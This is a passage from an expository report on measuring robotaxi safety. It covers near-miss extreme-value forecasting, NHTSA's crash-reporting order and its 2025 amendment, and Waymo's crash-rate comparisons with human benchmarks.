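3. For each of these, calculate the excess y, meaning how far it fell below the threshold. An encounter of 1.1 seconds has an excess of 0.4, and a crash has an excess of 1.5. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for the tail of a dataset, to the excesses. Under this curve, the chance that an encounter's excess is greater than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
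4. Set y to 1.5 to get the chance that an encounter ends in contact, and multiply by 2,000.

The scale σ describes how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each further step towards contact removes the same fraction of the remaining encounters. If ξ is negative, the tail has an end point, beyond which nothing happens. If it is positive, extremes are more common. With σ = 0.2 seconds, the forecast depends heavily on ξ:

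| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter ends in contact | Forecast crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 270 | 7.4 |

With 2,000 encounters and a true ξ of zero, the standard error of ξ is about 0.02, and the 95% interval for the forecast is roughly 0.4 to 2.9 crashes per million miles. Counting crashes would take about 3.8 million miles to give the same precision, so using near misses cuts the driving needed by nearly three-quarters. The reduction is larger when crashes are rarer. If σ were 0.125, the forecast would be one crash every 81 million miles, and a million miles of near misses would give as precise an estimate as counting crashes over about 43 million miles. But that forecast could be wrong by a factor of 15 in either direction.

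For a small fleet, the uncertainty is large even in the easier case. At the rate in the example, Nuro's 157,561 test miles in 2025 would have produced about 315 such encounters, which leaves the forecast uncertain by a factor of about 11 in either direction. Nuro's software may also have changed several times during the year, and the shape of the tail may have changed with it, so pooling encounters from several versions may give a result that doesn't describe any of them.

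These intervals also assume that the curve is correct all the way to contact, where there are few or no data to check it. There are two reasons to doubt this assumption for automated cars.

If a car is programmed to keep a minimum margin, its encounters will bunch up above that margin and the fitted ξ will probably be negative. In the top row of the table, the curve ends at a time to collision of 0.17 seconds, so the model gives a crash zero probability. The data show only that the car keeps its distance from the things it detects.

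Also, some crashes may not belong to the tail. Suppose the cars in the example also fail to detect one obstacle every 500,000 miles and hit it at full speed. That would add two crashes per million miles and nearly triple the true rate. The 2,000 near misses will contain no trace of the problem unless the cars also narrowly miss undetected obstacles and somebody records those near misses.

The forecast also depends on the measure used, because the two cars approaching the stopped van have the same time to collision but need different amounts of braking. Any such forecast predicts only contact, so an analyst would still need an injury-risk model to predict deaths.

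The method can still work when the near misses are realistic, as in the simulation study described earlier. That study covered human traffic, for which crash records already exist. Nobody can make the same check for a new automated fleet until the fleet has had enough crashes, and by then the forecast is less necessary.

### Are near misses and crashes the same kind of event?

The problem of undetected obstacles is an example of Knipling's general objection that non-crash events differ in kind from serious crashes. The truck and 100-Car data described earlier support the objection, because drivers nearly always reacted in the recorded near misses but often did nothing before the crashes.

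One reply is that near misses can be useful without resembling crashes. Li and colleagues describe a long debate over whether the two are different by definition, and argue that the test should be whether both lead to the same conclusions for a given purpose. A highway engineer with money to rebuild ten junctions needs only a roughly correct ranking of junctions by crash risk, and hard braking might provide that in Virginia even if its causes differ from those of crashes. This argument is much weaker for a company that changes its software, because the change may affect near misses and crashes differently.

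Guo and colleagues, driver-distraction researchers cited in the hard-braking study, proposed a stricter test. They argued that near-crashes can stand in for crashes if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly correlated. Most validation work has concentrated on the correlation, because establishing causes takes detailed investigation of individual crashes. The hard-braking study, for example, found a correlation, which was weak in California, and did not examine causes.

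The Google team also compared all hard braking with all police-reported crashes, the kind of mixed comparison Knipling criticised. Comparing hard braking with rear-end crashes alone would be a better test, and closer to the narrow comparisons he accepted. California could do something similar for automated cars, because its reports record what the car was braking for. If cars braked for pedestrians more often on the same roads, and more of that braking came late, that would be a reasonable warning about collisions with pedestrians.

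A count of hard braking would still miss the pedestrians the car never detected. The DMV could investigate how large that gap is for automated cars, because after any collision in testing it can ask for the sensor data, speed and braking commands from the 30 seconds before impact. The share of collisions in which the car didn't try to brake or steer away before hitting something would be a direct estimate of how many crashes a count of hard braking cannot predict.

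## What can the federal crash reports show?

California's braking and disengagement data cover one state and mostly testing, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires crash reports from across the country, including from commercial service. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

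The order applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators, not to individual drivers. It covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What companies must report

A crash is reportable only if the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because a driver took over at the last second. The Pony.ai car that hit a centre divider 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down would count. So would a crash just after someone tried to switch the system on, even if it did not turn on.

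The definition of a crash is also broad. It includes any impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company has to report a crash even if its automated car touched nothing, for example if the car's braking allegedly made one driver swerve into another. Companies must also act on allegations, such as a customer's complaint or a news story, without waiting to verify them.

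Companies must report serious crashes within five calendar days of learning about them. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes belong in each group, effective June 16, 2025. The table compares it with the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (April 2023).

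| Crash | Rule until June 15, 2025 | Rule since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | One day | Five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is involved | One day, even if nobody hit the person | Five days, if a vehicle hit the person |
| An airbag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, ADS | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, Level 2 | Five days | No report |
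| Other ADS crash, damage above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly |
| Other ADS crash, damage of $1,000 or less, the car hit something | Monthly | Monthly |
| Other ADS crash, damage of $1,000 or less, another vehicle hit the car | Monthly | No report |
| Other Level 2 crash | No report | No report |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) acknowledges that the agency itself often didn't follow up for several days.

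The $1,000 rule matters mainly when another vehicle hits the automated car. If a robotaxi clips a parked van, the crash must be reported however slight the damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, explains that the agency wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary car.

The threshold for monthly reports depends on property damage, not injury, so a crash that injures someone can go unreported. In September 2026, a car ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light in Atlanta, and a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. Waymo filed the crash as a monthly report, and The Machine Record, a website that reproduces the federal filings, lists no hospitalization. If the damage had been expected to cost $1,000 or less, Waymo would not have had to report the crash at all. NHTSA states in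 its notice that such crashes are still reportable if someone is injured, but that is true only if someone goes to hospital or the crash meets another criterion.

### A lower count with no change in safety

Suppose, using invented figures, a fleet drives 10 million miles a year on the same streets with the same software, and has an identical set of 50 crashes in the year before the amendment and the year after it.

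| Kind of crash | Crashes each year | Reports under the old rule | Reports under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visit, airbag, tow-away or person struck | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other, damage above $1,000 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, the car hit something | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, another vehicle hit the car | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The reported rate falls 40%, from 5 crashes per million miles to 3, although the actual crash rate has not changed. The new threshold could even hide an increase in crashes. If every kind of crash became 20% more common in the second year, the fleet would have 60 crashes but file only 36 reports, and its reported rate would still fall by 28%.

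The severity ratio also changes, from ten reported crashes per severe crash (the top row) under the old rule to six under the new one. Applying the old ratio to the new total would give an estimate of three severe crashes instead of five.

The amendment also ended a rule that every company connected with a crash had to report it separately. The number of reports, as opposed to crashes, would therefore have fallen even without the damage threshold.

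An analyst can avoid most of these problems by comparing only the crashes in the top row, since companies had to report them for automated driving systems both before and after the change. This leaves a much smaller sample. With five such crashes a year, even a doubling to ten could easily be due to chance.

The threshold may also affect companies unevenly. Each company judges for itself whether it can reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000. The same bump might cost $400 to repair on a car with a plain bumper and several thousand dollars on one with a lidar sensor in the corner, so two equally safe fleets could file different numbers of reports.

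### The totals so far

According to federal data in the California Assembly's background paper of June 2026, companies had reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor, seven were serious, and the other 28 were presumably moderate or of unknown severity.

The overall numbers agree reasonably well with other counts. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) and *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), both NHTSA presentations, analyse the same 1,493 unique crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Adding the Assembly's 927 gives about 2,420. Platform Aeronaut's independent tally, *NHTSA safety records*, lists 2,686, about 11% more, which is unsurprising because it runs into July 2026 and counts reports rather than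 unique crashes.

The severity figures are less certain because the Assembly's paper does not explain how its staff handled duplicate reports or crashes whose severity companies later revised. The two deaths do match the number of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by the time its fleet had driven 127 million miles.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, nearly six times the Assembly's figure. That number is a forecast the agency uses to estimate how much paperwork the order creates, not a count of crashes.

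Reported crashes averaged about 370 a year in the first four years, so 927 is a large increase, especially given the higher reporting threshold. The increase is weak evidence about safety because fleets were growing quickly. There were roughly 270 reported crashes for each death or serious injury, but this ratio isn't the chance that a minor crash will escalate. It depends partly on which minor crashes companies had to report, and that requirement changed in 2025.

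### Who caused the crash?

At 2:53 one morning in June 2026, a Waymo car with its automated system engaged was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An SUV came up from behind at high speed, crossed two lanes and hit the back of the car. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's account is on The Machine Record's page *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

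Waymo had to report this crash within five days because someone went to hospital. In a tally by severity, it counts the same as a crash in which a robotaxi runs a red light and seriously injures a cyclist. But if Waymo's account is right, its software did nothing wrong, and even much better driving by the robotaxi would have made little difference.

Excluding crashes that other people caused would require someone to decide which those are. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes a harder case from Las Vegas the following month. The Waymo was signalling right and slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit it from behind. The SUV then struck a utility pole and rolled back into the Waymo. The SUV's driver was seriously injured. Stopping at a stop sign is normal, but whether the robotaxi contributed to the crash depends on how sharply it slowed.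 Waymo, which has the most to lose from a finding of fault, wrote the description and did not give the deceleration.

Both crashes almost certainly came too late to be included in the Assembly's tally. Adding them to its seven serious-injury crashes makes nine, and in at least two of those a human driver hit a robotaxi from behind. Better software would prevent few crashes like the one in Scottsdale or the rear-end collisions in California's data, which weakens any forecast based on a robotaxi's own mistakes.

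Minor rear-end contacts might help predict serious rear-end crashes, since they are milder versions of the same event. But the 2025 amendment removed the lightest contacts from the data. Researchers can now count the serious cases better than the minor ones, which makes it harder to estimate how often a minor contact becomes serious.

Remote operators make it even harder to tell what caused a crash. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed four more ADS crash reports, one of them classified as a remote operator collision. Like the Houston crash, such a collision could result from a software fault, an operator's mistake or a poor video connection. A count of crashes with the automated system engaged does not separate these causes.

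### Limits that NHTSA acknowledges

NHTSA publishes the data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which lists several problems with the data. The most serious is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so researchers have to find mileage elsewhere before they can compare fleets.

Companies also differ in how much they know about their own crashes. Robotaxi operators watch their fleets closely and usually have detailed sensor records. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some send little data back to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains. A carmaker whose vehicles report every airbag deployment automatically can seem more dangerous than one whose vehicles don't.

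Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments involving Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance between January and September 2026, 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere. Both figures had more than doubled in a year. The 2025 amendment can't explain the rise, because airbag deployments were reportable throughout. Drivers may have used the system far more, but the federal data can't show how much of the increase that explains. The 950 crashes also don't show that Tesla's system is worse than that of a manufacturer with less information about its cars.

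Some reports are duplicates because companies may file updates, and two companies with different information may both report the same crash. NHTSA gives these reports matching identifiers, but the identifiers can be missing or wrong when a report has an incorrect vehicle number. Companies have also sometimes confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems, and NHTSA is still correcting the errors.

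First reports can be incomplete or wrong because companies must file before they have verified the facts. Waymo's narrative of the Scottsdale crash puts the city in California. More seriously, Tesla first filed the 2 mph Austin crash as property damage and later added the hospital visit. A company must update a report when it receives important new information but does not have to look for it, so an injury that someone notices two days later may never appear in the data.

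Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are some of the most useful fields for finding a fault. McDee connected Tesla's collisions with chains in Austin and Dallas because the circumstances were the same. Without the narratives, the crashes would probably look like two low-speed collisions with fixed objects. NHTSA also removes exact dates and personal information, and the Scottsdale narrative is public without its street names.

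### What critics wanted changed

In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order's paperwork approval for three years. Most of the fourteen comments supported renewal, including one from AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle administrators. Virginia's and Texas's transportation departments, IIHS and Consumer Reports (2026) were among those that raised concerns about confidentiality or about checking that the public reports are accurate and complete. NHTSA answered that federal law prevents it from sharing confidential information even with state governments. It also said it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints.

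Other commenters thought the order covered too much. One wanted to remove Level 2 systems from it, but NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association for carmakers, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes, and NHTSA refused that too.

The agency also turned down suggestions that it collect total mileage, near misses and independently verified reports. Its strongest objection is to verification, because the order requires companies to report while the evidence is fresh, and checking each report first would cause delays. Its objection to mileage is weaker, because companies already send California their miles each month or quarter. Reporting a national total would add little work and would let outsiders calculate a crash rate.

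### Finding defects

NHTSA's main reply to critics who want better statistics is that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. In the original order, the agency cited the law's preventive purpose and argued that the search for defects should not wait for injuries or deaths.

The order therefore relies only on the claim that a single minor event can reveal a fault, not on any link between rates. An analyst reads each report and looks for anything that deserves further questions. NHTSA expects this to take about 15 minutes in most cases. Once an investigation begins, NHTSA can ask the company for mileage, and some investigations end in recalls.

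For spotting early signs of serious failures, prompt reports matter more than precise ones. NHTSA requires monthly rather than quarterly reports of less serious crashes, partly because companies can change their software over the air. With quarterly reports, a fault might reach the whole fleet and cause several crashes before the agency heard about the first.

After reviewing thousands of reports, NHTSA concluded that "fender bender" incidents with minor damage are less likely to lead to useful action than the crashes it still requires companies to report, though its notice gives no figures to support this. Under the 2025 rule, companies must still report a 2 mph bump into a tree stump, because the car hit something, but they no longer have to report many equally gentle bumps when another driver hits the car. A forecaster would want this kind of sorting if the dropped events really are uninformative.

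That assumption fails for at least one known type of fault, braking for false alarms, which could cause a series of minor rear-end collisions before anyone is badly hurt. Companies no longer have to report collisions that cause little damage. NHTSA would still receive reports of the worse collisions, but it would have to rely on news stories and complaints like those about Cruise to learn of the early ones.

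## Do driverless fleets with fewer minor crashes also have fewer serious ones?

The federal reports are not enough to answer this question because they don't include mileage. Waymo, however, publishes its rider-only miles, the miles its cars drive with no human driver in the vehicle. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million of these miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. No other operator publishes enough mileage for the same test.

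According to Waymo, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Most of the injuries are slight, so injury crashes can stand in for minor events. Waymo had fewer of both, which is consistent with the triangle. But the reductions were not proportional, so estimating serious crashes from injury crashes would have given the wrong number.

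### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there.

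The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with someone after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, yet it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

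Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo assumes 100 for every 68 on record, which raises the injury benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious crashes.

Waymo counts one of its own crashes as serious only if it listed the injury as serious or fatal in its federal report and police recorded someone as killed or incapacitated in theirs. If Waymo can't get the police report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown".

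### Three serious crashes instead of ten

Waymo's percentages and mileages imply these counts:

| Outcome | Human benchmark over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 286 | 13 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

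The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each serious one, while Waymo has 61, with three serious crashes among 183. If the same share of Waymo's injury crashes had been serious as in the human benchmark, the expected number would be about 10. The count would then fall between 5 and 17 about 95% of the time, and be three or fewer only 0.8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's ratio runs from about 21 to nearly 300, which just excludes the human ratio. Waymo's ratio is probably higher than the human one, but how much higher is very uncertain.

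The correction for unreported crashes affects this comparison more than it affects the 82% figure, because it adds injury crashes to the human total but no serious ones. Without it, human drivers would have 12 injury crashes for each serious one, and the forecast for Waymo would be 15 serious crashes.

A few missing cases could matter even more because the serious count is small. The Scottsdale crash of June 2026, which seriously injured an SUV's driver, seems to be missing from the total. Waymo's published figures for December 2025 imply one serious crash in the Phoenix area, and its June 2026 figures still imply one. Perhaps Waymo had not received the police report, or the officer graded the injury as less than incapacitating.

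Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, found two driverless Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024 in which the federal reports described an injury as serious. Adding the two fatal crashes of 2025 and the Scottsdale crash makes five, assuming that nobody was at the wheel in Scottsdale. That lowers Waymo's ratio to 37. If Waymo had the same ratio as human drivers, a count of five or fewer would occur about one time in 18. The five are not strictly comparable with the benchmark, because the companies' category of "serious" differs from the police category of "incapacitated". The evidence that Waymo's ratio differs from the human one depends on how two or three people's injuries were graded.

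### Why the ratio might differ

A fleet's severity ratio depends on which kinds of crash it has. Waymo sorts injury crashes by type for both sides:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Share | Waymo | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 39% | 15 | 8% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 17% | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 9% | 7 | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 7% | 2 | 1% |
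| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 7% | 12 | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 6% | 9 | 5% |
| Secondary (follows from an earlier collision) | 55 | 5% | 23 | 13% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 4% | 8 | 4% |
| Other | 55 | 5% | 19 | 10% |

Waymo has nearly eliminated intersection crashes but only halved rear-end ones, so rear-end crashes make up almost half of its remaining crashes. They also tend to be milder. In the human benchmark, there are 0.60 airbag crashes per injury crash at intersections and 0.34 per rear-end injury crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police after 72% of the side-on collisions and 20% of the rear-end collisions in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles.

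Waymo does not break its serious crashes down by type, but an extreme assumption gives a sense of how much the mix of crash types could explain. Suppose that rear-end crashes were never serious. All 58 serious crashes in the human benchmark would then come from its 855 other injury crashes. At the same rate, Waymo's 95 other injury crashes would include about 6.4 serious ones. Three or fewer would not be surprising, since that happens about 12% of the time when 6.4 are expected. The mix of crashes could therefore plausibly account for much of the gap between ten and three, and chance for the rest.

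The shift away from intersection crashes was already present in earlier data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, analysed Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes at intersections is still 96% at nearly five times that mileage.

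A comparison that doesn't depend on mileage gives a similar result. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort federal crash narratives from every operator into the crash types used in a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, were between a quarter and a half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers the two counts are equal, because every rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle.

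Automated cars were also much more often stopped at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. This lowers severity because only one vehicle brings energy to the collision. Teoh and colleagues found that the share of crashes they considered police-reportable, or possibly so, rose with the automated car's speed, from 14% when it was stopped to 43% at 11 to 44 mph and 55% at 45 mph or more.

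Being hit while stopped also explains why the two airbag rows in the table differ. A rear impact may set off the striking car's airbags but not the struck car's, so counting only airbags in the Waymo itself leaves out many of the crashes that other drivers cause. In the human benchmark, there are 4.9 crashes that set off the vehicle's own airbags for each serious crash. At that ratio, Waymo's 13 would imply 2.6 serious crashes, close to the three it had. But no one chose this measure in advance, so the match is weaker evidence that it can forecast serious crashes. The same calculation on earlier figures, from Waymo's first 127 million miles, gives 1.4 serious crashes, but three had already happened by then.

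Empty cars complicate all of these ratios. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones. Injuries occurred in 14% of the driverless crashes where the automated car was empty, 44% of those where it had passengers, and 66% of the crashes of human-driven vehicles. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in injuries to unoccupied cars. But this probably does not explain Waymo's high severity ratio. A passenger whose stopped car is bumped from behind is likely to report a slight injury, if any, so filling the empty cars would mostly add injury crashes that aren't serious.

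Tow-aways can overstate the severity of crashes involving automated cars. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed, even though the automated car was usually the one standing still. Fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, sometimes because of just a displaced sensor. Counting every tow as a severe crash gives driverless cars ten times the human share of severe reversing crashes, while counting only tows of the other vehicle gives them none.

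### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from the automated side instead of adding unreported crashes to the human side, as Waymo does. They began with 977 unique incidents in the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded those on private property, those with a human driving, and events that weren't really crashes. They then read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

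Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas, a 68% reduction. Here too, the reduction was larger for more severe crashes. It was 81% for injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate, while its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

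Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 implied by its benchmark.

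San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, almost identical to Teoh and colleagues' human rates. In Austin, Waymo's benchmark is 2.2 and their rate is 1.4. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 4.6 and theirs is 1.3. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense districts where its cars drive, which makes it a better match for Waymo's own driving. Waymo has 85% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its own uncorrected benchmark, and about 48% fewer than Teoh and colleagues' rate.

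### Comparing cities

Waymo's benchmark can also test the claim about levels among human drivers, because it covers five cities with very different crash rates. The rates are per million miles, and the last column gives Waymo's actual number of serious crashes.

| City | Human injury crashes | Human serious crashes | Waymo injury crashes | Waymo serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1 in 92 million miles |
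| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0 in 67 million |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0 in 21 million |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0 in 9 million |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 2 in 82 million |

For human drivers, the five cities rank in the same order by injury crashes as by serious crashes. Four of them have between 17 and 20 injury crashes per serious crash, and Atlanta has about 29. This supports the triangle better than most of the industrial evidence does. However, the same police forces record both kinds of crash, so a force that records more crashes of both kinds would strengthen the pattern.

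Human drivers' severity ratio thus carries over fairly well from one city to another, such as from Los Angeles to Phoenix, because the drivers and their mistakes are broadly similar. It carries over badly to Waymo, which has removed some kinds of crash but not others.

Comparing Waymo's cities does not test whether fewer minor crashes go with fewer serious ones. Los Angeles has Waymo's highest injury rate and no serious crashes. But at one serious crash per 61 injury crashes, we would expect only about one among the 58 injury crashes there, so zero is not surprising.

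### Comparing periods

According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo used the rates of low-severity events to track longer-term improvement because severe events were too rare to support statistical conclusions from its 6.1 million miles with test drivers. This is sensible if the ratio of severe to minor events stays roughly constant as the software changes.

Subtracting each published total from the next gives figures for three periods. These figures leave out Atlanta, which Waymo added in 2026, and may be slightly off if the company revised older cases.

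| Rider-only miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes, any vehicle | Per million miles | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 127 million | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 | 3 |
| Next 44 million, to December 2025 | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Next 92 million, to June 2026 | 54 | 0.59 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 |

Neither the fall in the injury rate nor the absence of later serious crashes is distinguishable from chance, so the two changes don't show that the minor measure moves with the serious one. If the true injury rate had stayed the same, a fall as large as the one after the first 127 million miles would happen about one time in ten. If every injury crash had the same chance of being serious, all three serious ones would be among the first 94 about 15% of the time. The most recent serious crashes are also the most likely to be awaiting a police report. The other minor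 measure, airbag crashes per mile, was as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first period.

Earlier injury rates also have not predicted later serious crashes by city. At 127 million miles, Los Angeles and San Francisco had the highest injury rates and Phoenix the lowest. Waymo has recorded no serious crash in any city since, so whether that ranking predicts them cannot yet be tested.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the 7.1 million miles to October 2023. That rate is based on only three crashes, so the increase to the later rate of 0.74 is weak evidence that the fleet became much more dangerous.

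Insurers pricing robotaxi fleets face the same shortage of data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities to estimate how much weight to give each city's own crash record when predicting its future crashes. The estimates ranged from 12% to 46%, with the rest of the weight going to experience elsewhere, much as in Hauer's method. Jang's model also treats each software release as a possible change in risk. A city's record of serious crashes would get far less weight, because there were only three in total.

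Measuring Waymo's rate of serious crashes to within 20% would take about 96 such crashes. At three per 271 million miles, Waymo would have to drive 8.7 billion miles to have that many. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace the measurement would take about 40 years. The growing fleet will shorten that time, but the software will have changed many times before the measurement is complete.

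### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo employees did most of this analysis, and the company has a stake in the result. Outsiders can check much of it because Waymo publishes its method, its miles by area and the identifiers of the crashes it counted. Several of the papers have also passed peer review. The transportation researcher Noah Goodall, interviewed in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, called Waymo the best of the companies doing such work. His interviewer considered the human baseline the harder problem.

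The institute's study used its own crash coding and human benchmark, but its mileage also came from Waymo. An error in that mileage would affect both analyses, though Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase an 82% reduction. The researchers were more worried about the other operators, which publish little or no mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that federal data collection is too weak to keep track of driverless fleets as they expand.

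The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a fleet can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because, according to Waymo, nobody knows how many miles they drive. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) instead compares driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, who do similar work on the same streets. An insurance study covering 25 million Waymo miles found 90% fewer injury claims than for drivers of recent car models and 92% fewer than for all drivers. A different benchmark would change the severity ratio if careful drivers have fewer of the worst crashes, as the Australian evidence on extreme behaviour suggests.

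Freeways are a bigger gap in forecasting from these figures. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles to analyse. Teoh and colleagues judged 18% of automated-car crashes police-reportable, or possibly so, on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph. The second figure comes from only 16 crashes, but crashes at higher speeds are expected to be more severe. A ratio of 61 injury crashes per serious one, measured at city speeds, could therefore make a freeway fleet look much safer than it is.

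There are still too few deaths to calculate a meaningful ratio, and Waymo does not report them separately. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been expected to be involved in 2.8 over its first 127 million miles, and it was involved in two. Raifman divided the same miles by the same two crashes, which made Waymo look worse than the average driver, partly because the national figure counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and covers all roads, including freeways. Two crashes are too few to establish whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The 82% reduction in injury crashes does not establish it either, since that would require knowing how often Waymo's injury crashes become fatal.

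## Did minor faults come before the serious failures that have happened?

Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to compare rates, but individual cases can test the claim that a single minor event can reveal a dangerous fault. The questions for each case are what minor events came first, whether they shared the mechanism of the serious failure, whether any public count included them, and whether anyone acted on them.

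### Uber in Tempe

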